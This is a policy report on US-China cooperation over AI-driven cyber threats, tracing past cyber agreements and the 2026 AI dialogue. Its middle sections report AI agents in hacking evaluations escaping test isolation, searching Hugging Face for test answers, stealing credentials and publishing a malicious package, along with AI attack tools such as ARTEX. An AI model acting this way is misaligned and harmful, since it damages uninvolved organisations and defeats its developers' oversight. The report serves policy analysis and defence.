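# US-China cooperation on cybersecurity and safeguards for advanced AI

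## What cyber risks from advanced AI do the United States and China share?

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced AI, meaning the most capable general models. A model that can write software can also read it and find the flaws that intruders use to break into computer systems. This ability improved quickly during 2026, and both governments came to see it as a danger to themselves as well as a tool to use against each other. In early September, *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) cited a Nikkei Asia report that curbing AI-directed cyberattacks topped the US agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House.

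A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break in. It may be a programmer's mistake that nobody has noticed for ten years, or a password that an administrator never changed.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the user after each answer, an agent can keep running commands, reading the results and trying something else for hours. The cyber agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have jointly warned that agents can have too much access to outside systems, behave unpredictably and act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

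An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep these parameters on their own machines and sell access to the models, so they can monitor for abuse and cut off customers. Once a developer publishes the parameters, anyone can run and alter the model, and no one can recall it.

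### What AI changes in an attack

Most intrusions go through the same stages. The attackers survey the target to learn which machines can be reached from the internet and what software they run. They look for a vulnerability and use it to get in. They collect passwords from the first machine and move on to others. Finally, they copy data, lock it for ransom or destroy it. People with scarce skills used to have to do all this themselves. An AI agent can do much of the surveying and the trial and error by itself, against many targets at once.

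The FBI reported in an alert of 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that some AI-run intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access, the kind of control reserved for administrators, in under three hours. It also said that people with minimal technical expertise could now run complex operations against several targets at a time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judged that AI was unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

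### Criminals, governments and agents without orders

Three different dangers follow, and they put Washington and Beijing in quite different positions.

Criminals or third states can use AI to attack targets in either country. Both governments then have an interest in protecting the victims. Each also has some reason to want the other's networks free of compromised machines, since attackers often use these to reach their targets.

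Either government can also use AI against the other. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Imran Khalid, 2026) cites a suspected Chinese state-linked group that used Anthropic's Claude model to automate espionage against roughly 30 organisations, and press reports that the US National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive operations.

The newest danger is that an AI agent breaks into a system nobody told it to attack. There is no enemy to deter, and the agent's owner may not know about the break-in. It can be very hard for the victim to tell from its logs alone whether the intruder was a stray agent from an American laboratory, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, so an accident could turn into a dispute between states.

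### Break-ins that nobody ordered

This last danger was mostly speculative until July 2026, when Hugging Face was breached. Hugging Face is a New York company whose website hosts AI models and datasets from developers around the world, including Chinese developers.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent system had entered part of its production infrastructure and reached internal datasets and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). By then its staff had recovered a log of more than 17,000 events, called in outside specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but they did not know whose agents these were or which model had powered them.

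Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing how well several models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models reached the internet and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's answers. They also used accounts on four other online services.

The damage was limited. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some of Hugging Face's source code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had gone out to its users. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but that the events did not affect OpenAI's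 customer data or products. Khalid puts the number of agents at nearly 700.

For relations between states, the timing of the incident matters more than the damage. The agents first broke into an outside system on 9 July. OpenAI's security team noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July. For ten days, then, the developer did not know what its agents were doing to other companies, and for several days Hugging Face knew it had an intruder but not who it was. Both firms are American, and they were soon on good terms. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as saying he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". If the same agents had broken into a Chinese state bank, Beijing would have had a log of hostile actions coming from American machines and no particular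 reason to think they were accidental. The incident channel, a line for warnings that the two governments agreed in September to set up, is intended for such situations.

OpenAI's announcement prompted its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one case, a model extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the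 package, including one at a security company, whose systems the model then entered. In the third case, the model compromised a company's application but stopped once its written reasoning identified the target as real. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, among transcripts that its first scan had missed. It then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures in the models, but in September it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had explained away good evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no coordination between agents and no attempt at concealment. In a separate case, the UK AI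 Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, to which the testers had deliberately connected it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges this case.

Meta and Google then confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported the Google case in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

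Each of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents began when a company asked a model to hack something with safeguards off, and the model hacked the wrong thing. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked it. This is only partly reassuring, because developers have to run tests of this kind to learn how dangerous a model is, and Chinese developers face the same need. No Chinese company appears in the disclosures, but this may reflect differences in what companies publish rather than in how well they contain their agents.

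### The attacks of autumn 2026

The evidence that people are using AI in cyberattacks covers many more cases, but much less is public about each.

ARTEX is a free program that uses a language model to test a network's defences, and is meant to help organisations find their own weak points. According to an FBI alert in JC Post, various attackers had used it against other people's networks since at least August 2026, in finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and other sectors. Attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another campaign, they compromised customers of a single cloud backup service, then tried to sign in at more than 2,250 downstream organisations.

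On 5 December the FBI extended its warning about one AI tool to AI tools in general. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) reports campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's official name for AI and does not mean AI that surpasses humans.) In the same week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

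On 24 November, Britain's NCSC announced that it too had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The article also notes that ARTEX was reportedly behind a compromise of the European Commission in October. Three weeks before that announcement, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned that incidents in Britain could soon increase more sharply than ever before, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

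The British and American agencies agree on the direction of the trend, but their warnings give no good measure of its size. The British agency attached no figure to its "marked rise", and Horne's warning was a forecast. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) points out that the FBI gave no count of incidents and named no victims, and adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the runs. The public warnings also contain little about who is responsible. Martin reports that the FBI believes both criminals and state-sponsored groups have used ARTEX, but the December notice identifies neither.

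### Why the harm crosses borders

China and the United States have spent years trying to depend less on each other's technology, but they still run much of the same software. The clearest example is Linux, the free operating system on which most of the world's servers run. Kylin, which Chinese government offices use in place of Microsoft Windows, is a version of Linux. A flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, therefore affects both countries at the same time.

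AI is finding large numbers of such flaws. According to Horne, whom Martin quotes, the kernel's maintainers patched more than a thousand in one month of autumn 2026. A published fix protects those who install it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was, and organisations differ enormously in how fast they update. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC had already told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates and the risk of widespread exploitation that comes with it.

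Programmers in both countries also build on the same public libraries of ready-made code. The malicious package that Anthropic's model published was in the main library for the Python language, where anyone could install it. The security company that suffered most was not the target, and Anthropic says the model did not know the company existed. Only luck and the library's own scanners kept the number of affected systems at fifteen, and those systems could have been in any country.

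Banking is another shared system. Banks in China and the United States exchange payment instructions with the rest of the world through SWIFT, a messaging network run by a cooperative in Belgium. A member with weak security can hurt the others. In 2016, well before AI agents, thieves broke into Bangladesh's central bank and used its SWIFT connection to order transfers from its account in New York, sending 81 million dollars to the Philippines. The thefts of data from South Korean financial firms this autumn were smaller, and no public evidence links them to SWIFT, but they show that attackers are already using AI tools against banks.

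All of this depends on the encryption that protects internet traffic everywhere. Skinner reports that in early December the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of that traffic, warned that advances in AI could threaten existing encryption standards. No country can replace those standards only for itself and keep trading with the others.

Open models are another shared risk, because a model published in either country is available in the other the same day. The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to publicly available attack programs, combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. The history of ARTEX suggests that withdrawing a program after its release does little to stop its spread. Its developer took it down on 8 October. A survey of internet scans up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, according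 to ThreatRoundup, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. Not all belong to attackers, since researchers use the program too.

Open models pose risks but can also help defenders, and the two governments' disputes over them are partly about trade. When staff at Hugging Face, an American company, tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the July break-in by an American laboratory's agents, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the attack logs looked like an attack. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own machines, and it helped them work out what the agents had done.

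### How new is the danger?

The NCSC reported the autumn rise, but it has also warned most firmly against exaggerating it. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the post behind the November warning, the agency stressed that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", Martin reports. The tools did not let attackers do anything that a typical attacker couldn't already do, but they were faster, more thorough and cheaper. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might not last. Good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Horne had said much the same at the start of November, when officials had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

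This is a serious objection to part of the case for cooperation. If good practice stops nearly all of these attacks, each government can do most of the work on its own by getting its hospitals, banks and ministries to install updates and retire old passwords. But many organisations have failed to do so for decades. They got away with it because human attackers didn't have time to probe every system, but AI agents do.

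The argument also applies better to criminals than to stray agents. Anthropic's models got in through ordinary weaknesses that good practice removes, but OpenAI's models used previously unknown flaws at Hugging Face, for which no fix was available.

A week after calling the autumn's attacks familiar, the NCSC sounded more worried. Two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, in which the designers had planted no flaw. The agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and urged organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. That result concerns the best models, whereas the agency said the autumn's attackers could make do with cheap open models or resold access. How long their attacks stay familiar depends on how soon models that anyone can download gain the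 stronger ability. In August, OpenAI expected that open models would "soon" match the models that had broken into Hugging Face.

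## What did earlier agreements on hacking and AI achieve?

Between 2013 and 2024, the United States and China set up a working group on hacking, promised not to steal trade secrets through computer networks, held one meeting on AI and issued one statement about AI and nuclear weapons. Only the promise on trade secrets, which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015, coincided with a measurable change in behaviour. Whether the promise caused that change is disputed, because recorded Chinese break-ins had already been falling for more than a year when the two presidents met.

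### The working group of 2013

In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, published a report that traced years of thefts from companies to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. Two months later the US and China set up a cyber working group. Christopher Painter, the US State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, and Dai Bing of the Chinese foreign ministry led its first meeting on 8 July, according to the BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets*.

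The timing was bad for the Americans. In June, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had told a Hong Kong newspaper that the agency had run more than 61,000 hacking operations worldwide, many of them against targets in Hong Kong and mainland China. Beijing could now easily answer any American complaint about hacking by pointing to these operations.

At China's demand, the United States agreed to discuss theft from companies separately from military hacking and espionage, and the 2015 agreement was later based on the same division. The meeting's only other results were plans for further work. USITO's *US-China S&ED, CWG and SSD Key Outcomes* (2013) mentions more talks on rules for state behaviour, closer cooperation between the two countries' computer emergency teams, and another session by the end of the year.

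On 19 May 2014 the US government charged five officers of the Chinese military's Unit 61398 with breaking into the networks of five companies and a trade union. These were the first US criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, one officer took Westinghouse's designs for nuclear power plant pipes while the company was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm. Another allegedly copied thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including its lawyers' advice on a trade case against Chinese competitors. No court has tested these allegations, since the officers never stood trial.

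China suspended the working group the same day. Its foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of a "lack of sincerity", denied that the Chinese government or military had ever stolen trade secrets by hacking, and called China the victim of large-scale American intrusions (China Daily, *China suspends cyber working group activities with US*, 2014). Within weeks, the United States wanted to restart the group and planned to ask China to do so that July (Pennington, *US seeks resumption of cyber talks with China*, 2014), but the group did not resume. A year later, the two countries' main annual dialogue ended with 127 listed outcomes, but *Was There Progress on Cyber at the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue?* (Segal, 2015) found no agreement on cyberspace among them.

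So the group lasted thirteen months and left almost nothing behind. It had no promise to enforce, and walking out cost China very little.

### What Obama and Xi agreed in 2015

By the summer of 2015, China had more to lose by refusing a deal. In April, Obama had signed an order that allowed his government to freeze the property of people involved in serious hacking. By mid-September, reports that the US was preparing sanctions against China were widespread, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. On 16 September, nine days before the summit, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", as the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* recounts.

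The agreement of 25 September consists of matching paragraphs in the lists of results that each government published after the summit, and is not a treaty. The lists are the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). Their versions of the cyber passage agree almost word for word, which is not always the case in US-China diplomacy.

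In the central promise of their 2015 cyber agreement, the US and China each pledged not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, by hacking in order to give companies or industries a competitive advantage. The promise doesn't cover intrusions that steal information unrelated to business, serve other purposes, or happen without a government's knowing support.

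The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. Each government could keep hacking the other's ministries, armed forces and weapons makers for reasons of national security. A few months before the summit, the US Office of Personnel Management had discovered the theft of records on some 22 million people, which American officials blamed on Chinese hackers. The agreement would not have forbidden that theft. This suited the United States, which spies on foreign governments but says it does not pass stolen secrets to American companies. Painter later said that the United States "didn't give up anything" to get the agreement (Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

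It is hard to tell which hacks the promise covers. FireEye noted that hackers often take data, such as navigation technology, that could be equally useful to an army, a security service or a manufacturer. Investigators can see which files left the network but usually not who used them. The word "knowingly" is also hard to apply, because FireEye often could not tell how far the state directed the Chinese groups it followed, which included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals.

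Other parts of the agreement received less attention. Both governments promised to respond in a timely way when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity, and to cooperate, within their own laws, in investigating crimes and reducing attacks from their territory. They agreed to create a group of senior experts on rules for state behaviour. They also set up a ministerial dialogue. The agreement named the Chinese ministries that would take part, and the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security would chair for the United States. The dialogue would meet twice a year and have a hotline for problems that arose in handling requests.

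The understanding between Obama and Xi on cyber theft included no inspections or agreed penalties. Standing beside Xi, Obama asked whether words would be "followed by actions" and left open the option of sanctions, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*.

### The dialogue and its hotline

Ministers met for the first time in December 2015. They agreed on what a request for help should contain and how quickly the other side should reply, and they planned an exercise in which officials would talk through an imagined attack, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). They put off deciding what the hotline would be used for.

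China's Ministry of Public Security announced in August 2016 that the hotline was working, eleven months after the two presidents had promised it. The experts' group had met in May, and afterwards American officials declined to assess China's conduct (Ching (2016), in *US Focusing Intently on China's Cyber Commitments*). In June the ministers settled the hotline's scope and procedures and planned a test before September, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). By then the two sides had set up temporary email addresses, which Dark Reading's *US, China Agree To Set Up A Cyber Hotline* (2016) reported were on the list of key achievements.

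By the third meeting, in December 2016, the plans had become quite practical. The two governments proposed to exchange samples of malicious software and the internet addresses of attacking machines, to tell each other whether the information was useful, and to keep a joint status report on criminal cases (U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016)).

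In October 2017, Donald Trump's first administration and China reaffirmed their 2015 promises, including the hotline, and made another round of talks in 2018 conditional on progress, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017). The 2018 round never took place.

The dialogue's achievements are hard to judge because the joint summaries don't give the number of requests or answers, or describe any incident that the hotline helped to settle, though more may have happened in private. The summaries do show that the two countries' police and security bureaucracies could run an exercise together and agree on a form for asking questions.

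### Did Chinese hacking fall?

The best public evidence is FireEye's study of June 2016. The company reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted a compromise whenever a group entered a victim's network from outside. It found 262 compromises, 182 of them in the networks of American organisations and 80 in 25 other countries.

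*The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* (Segal, 2016) reported that the monthly number of network breaches by China-based groups fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported a 90% drop in two years.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye saw a further dip just before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment. It concluded that the agreement was part of a longer change, not a turning point.

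Figures that the company released later are compatible with its earlier ones. Its chief technology officer, Grady Summers, said that it had investigated an average of 35 cases of Chinese espionage against companies per month in the years before the agreement and between three and ten per month afterwards, according to Nextgov's *US-China Cyber Dialogue to Continue Under Trump* (2016). These figures don't establish that cases dropped suddenly in September 2015, because an average over several years would hide a decline that started in the last of them.

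FireEye could count only the attacks it detected, mostly among its own customers. But it had no obvious motive to invent a decline, since it made its money from protecting against hacking. In the summer of 2016 it cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly blaming smaller and shorter investigations (International Business Times UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* (2016)).

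The break-ins did not stop, either. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, including semiconductor firms, an American healthcare organisation and an aerospace company. FireEye lists ten cases and did not report seeing business files leave a network after the agreement in any of them, though in two the intruders had apparently prepared files to take. The groups may have held back, or FireEye may have missed the thefts.

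### Why it fell

The first rival explanation for the decline is that Xi was reorganising the military for his own reasons. He was centralising control over hacking and punishing officials who used state resources for private business. Some of the early thefts look like side work for industry. According to the 2014 indictment, Unit 61398 assigned an officer to do programming for a state-owned company, including a "secret" database of intelligence about the iron and steel industries. Xi might have ended such arrangements to discipline his cyber forces, even without American pressure. The dates only partly fit this explanation. The new military branch for cyber operations was created on 31 December 2015, far too late to have started the decline, but the anti-corruption campaign and a new committee on internet security led by Xi were in place by early 2014.

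A second possibility is that the hackers learned to hide. Segal warned that a lack of evidence proves little here, and John Carlin, a senior US Justice Department official, agreed with FireEye that the attacks had become fewer but more focused. The former NSA official Dave Aitel said, "You don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING." FireEye also described a group that replaced its tools after a public report exposed them. If other groups did the same and FireEye failed to recognise them, its count would have dropped even if the number of thefts had not changed.

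The hackers may also have turned to targets in other countries. Kaspersky, a Russian security company cited by Segal, reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. Summers said that commercial hacking remained high in Europe and had risen in Asia.

American pressure may also help explain the decline in Chinese hacking, which began around the time of the May 2014 indictments of Chinese military officers. Many Americans had dismissed the indictments as a gesture because China would never hand the officers over, but FireEye thought Beijing had probably taken them much more seriously. The indictments match the timing of the decline better than any other American measure, but this is weak evidence because Chinese politics was changing in the same months.

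Chinese commercial hacking of American companies probably did fall, for several reasons, and the agreement probably helped keep it low for a time. Concealment could explain some of a 90% drop, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

### The accusations of 2018

In a March 2018 presidential memorandum ordering action on tariffs, the Trump administration declared that China "conducts and supports unauthorized intrusions into, and theft from," the networks of American companies (Federal Register (2018)). Because it was justifying tariffs, the administration had a reason to make the case sound strong. Painter, who had left office by then, told Mitchell that the underlying trade report did not make clear that China had broken its word. The report cited only one specific example from after 2015, the indictment of a Chinese technology company. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International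 Studies, a Washington research institute, said in Mitchell's article that "most people" thought the agreement was holding.

By November this was harder to maintain. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was now "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, though he also said the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. China's foreign ministry rejected the charge as baseless. The South China Morning Post reported both statements in *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*

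The most detailed accusation came on 20 December 2018, when US prosecutors charged two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Security researchers call their group APT10. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, the group broke into companies that manage other firms' computers and used that access to reach clients in at least twelve countries. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that this violated the 2015 commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). SecurityWeek reported that Britain also accused China of breaking a similar promise it had made to Britain in October 2015.

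These cases prove less than the announcements suggested. The campaign against managed service providers ran from 2014 into 2018, but the Justice Department's announcement does not date the individual thefts, so it does not show which came after the promise. Another indictment from that autumn, over jet engine technology, covers January 2010 to May 2015, according to The Washington Times (2018), which is entirely before the promise. As evidence of intent, Rosenstein pointed out that many of the victims worked in industries that Beijing had publicly chosen to promote. This is suggestive, but it does not show that any Chinese company received the files, and the charges remain allegations.

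The defendants indicted in 2014, however, were soldiers, while those indicted in December 2018 worked for a private company alongside the civilian intelligence service. If the indictments are representative, the military may have largely stopped stealing for Chinese industry while the intelligence service continued, perhaps more carefully. The agreement would then have led to less theft for about two years and a lasting reduction of unknown size.

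### The AI talks of 2024

Biden and Xi put AI on the official agenda in November 2023, when they met in Woodside, California, and agreed to hold government talks on its risks. The only meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the US delegation. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from other agencies.

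The American delegation described its approach to the safety of advanced AI and raised concerns about China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, especially those on chips, which Washington had said beforehand it would not negotiate. It also wanted the United Nations to play the main part in governing AI. The meeting ended without a joint statement, a promise or a date for the next session, and each government published its own account.

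Neither government has publicly explained why there was no second round. In August 2024, when the US national security adviser visited Beijing, China said that a second round would follow at a suitable time. Trump won the presidential election three months later, and the officials who had set up the channel left office in January 2025. Meanwhile, the dispute over chips had worsened. Official AI talks returned to the agenda only after the Beijing summit of May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

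The Geneva talks may have had some value that outsiders cannot see. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China whom Chow quotes, argues that such talks let US officials learn where Chinese AI is going and where it is failing. But the talks lasted only one day, and much of that was spent on grievances, so neither side is likely to have learned very much.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

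Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. It was the two presidents' first joint commitment of this kind about AI. Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a declaration that contained the same principle and had the support of about sixty countries.

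The short statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A military could still use AI to watch for incoming missiles, choose targets or advise a president who has ten minutes to decide. Many specialists worry more about these uses than about a machine that could launch weapons on its own. The presidents did not set up a body to work out the details or a way to check compliance.

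Nobody can say whether the agreement changed anything, because neither country is known to have planned to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. American policy already required human control. But China did agree to a limit on military AI, even though it had been reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons with the United States at all and had broken off arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. That is worth having, but it is no evidence that either government would give up a use of AI that it wanted.

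### What made the 2015 promise different

The 2015 agreement had features that the other efforts mostly lacked. It named a specific act, so an accuser could cite the text when claiming a violation. Painter said it had created a "measurable expectation of behavior". China faced sanctions if it refused to agree, and each government knew which officials to call in the other.

These features probably did not matter equally. The hotline opened in August 2016, when FireEye's monthly count had already fallen below ten, so it cannot have caused the decline. The agreement's wording also came too late to have started the decline. Of the features that people usually credit, only American pressure was present when the decline began.

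Pressure did not always work. The 2014 indictments also ended the working group, and many more charges in 2018 produced denials and no new agreement. One difference is that in September 2015 Xi could still avoid the sanctions by making a promise. By mid-2018 tariffs were already in force over many complaints besides hacking, so China could not have ended them by restraining its hackers. This is only one interpretation, since the general collapse in relations would explain the same facts.

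One success is not enough to show which feature mattered, particularly when all of them appeared together while Chinese politics was changing. The evidence is also one-sided, since most of it comes from American companies and officials, and there is no comparable count of US operations against Chinese firms.

The best-known promise of 2015 is also a poor model for some of the dangers of 2026. It covers only what governments do knowingly, and nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. The neglected promise, to answer requests for help promptly and reduce attacks coming from one's own territory, fits such a case much better because it applies whoever the attacker is. Neither government ever published the results of that part of the agreement.

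## What have the two governments agreed on AI in 2026?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Both governments published these promises in late September. American officials have since described two further understandings, but only in interviews: one on "minimum guardrails" for AI and one on keeping humans involved in military decisions. None of this forbids any kind of hacking or requires AI developers in either country to do anything.

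Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The May summit in Beijing

After the Geneva meeting of May 2024, the two governments held no official talks on AI for more than two years. Pressure to resume them grew in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic launched its Mythos model. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported before the summit that China had no access to a preview of the model, which had raised fears that someone could use it to break into Chinese software and financial systems.

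According to Chen, China had also suggested a formal dialogue led by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min. Finance officials were an unusual choice for a subject that includes computer attacks and weapons, but the two countries' finance and trade officials were already meeting regularly about tariffs.

The presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on it, according to Zhu (2026) in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two countries were leading AI powers and needed to work together. At that point, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*.

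The Asia Society paper blames the end of the Geneva channel mainly on the choice of negotiators. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that the two governments also wanted different things from those talks. Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw them more as one of several ways to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks.

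### The September round in New York

By July, several sources had told Reuters that the first round would take place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, with Bessent leading the American side. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who thought a first meeting was "unlikely to solve any major problems". He expected the negotiators to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, but the texts that followed do not define a frontier model.

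Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led talks in New York, mainly about trade, on the weekend before the summit. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, and mentioned tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and an extension of an earlier trade arrangement. It also said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The ministry did not say what they had discussed about AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the consultations as a whole "candid, in-depth and constructive".

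On the American side, Bessent focused on creating a channel for incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The result looked much more like China's proposal in May than like the Geneva talks, except that a more senior Chinese official took part. The arrangement makes sense because the negotiators know each other after eight meetings and have the attention of both presidents, which the Geneva delegations may not have had. But neither Bessent nor He runs his country's cyber defences, whereas the American chairs of the 2015 cybercrime dialogue led departments that could investigate a break-in. The arrangement also exposes the AI talks to tariff disputes. China walked out of the 2013 working group over a single set of indictments, and a trade war would give either side a much bigger reason to leave.

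### Two texts from Washington

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its list of results, *Fact Sheet* (2026), late on the last evening, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. Each document devotes three sentences to AI, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both passages.

| | White House | China's State Council |
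|---|---|---|
| The talks | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

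The two versions are so similar that the negotiators must have worked from a common draft. The most visible difference is the name of the technology. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and Berkowitz. The Chinese text, published hours later, doesn't use the term, so China may have agreed only that Americans could use President Trump's name for the technology.

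The terminology is mostly harmless, since both governments plainly mean the same technology. It could cause confusion if they ever write detailed rules for "SI incidents", because AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean machines that surpass humans. People at OpenAI would not have used the word for the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

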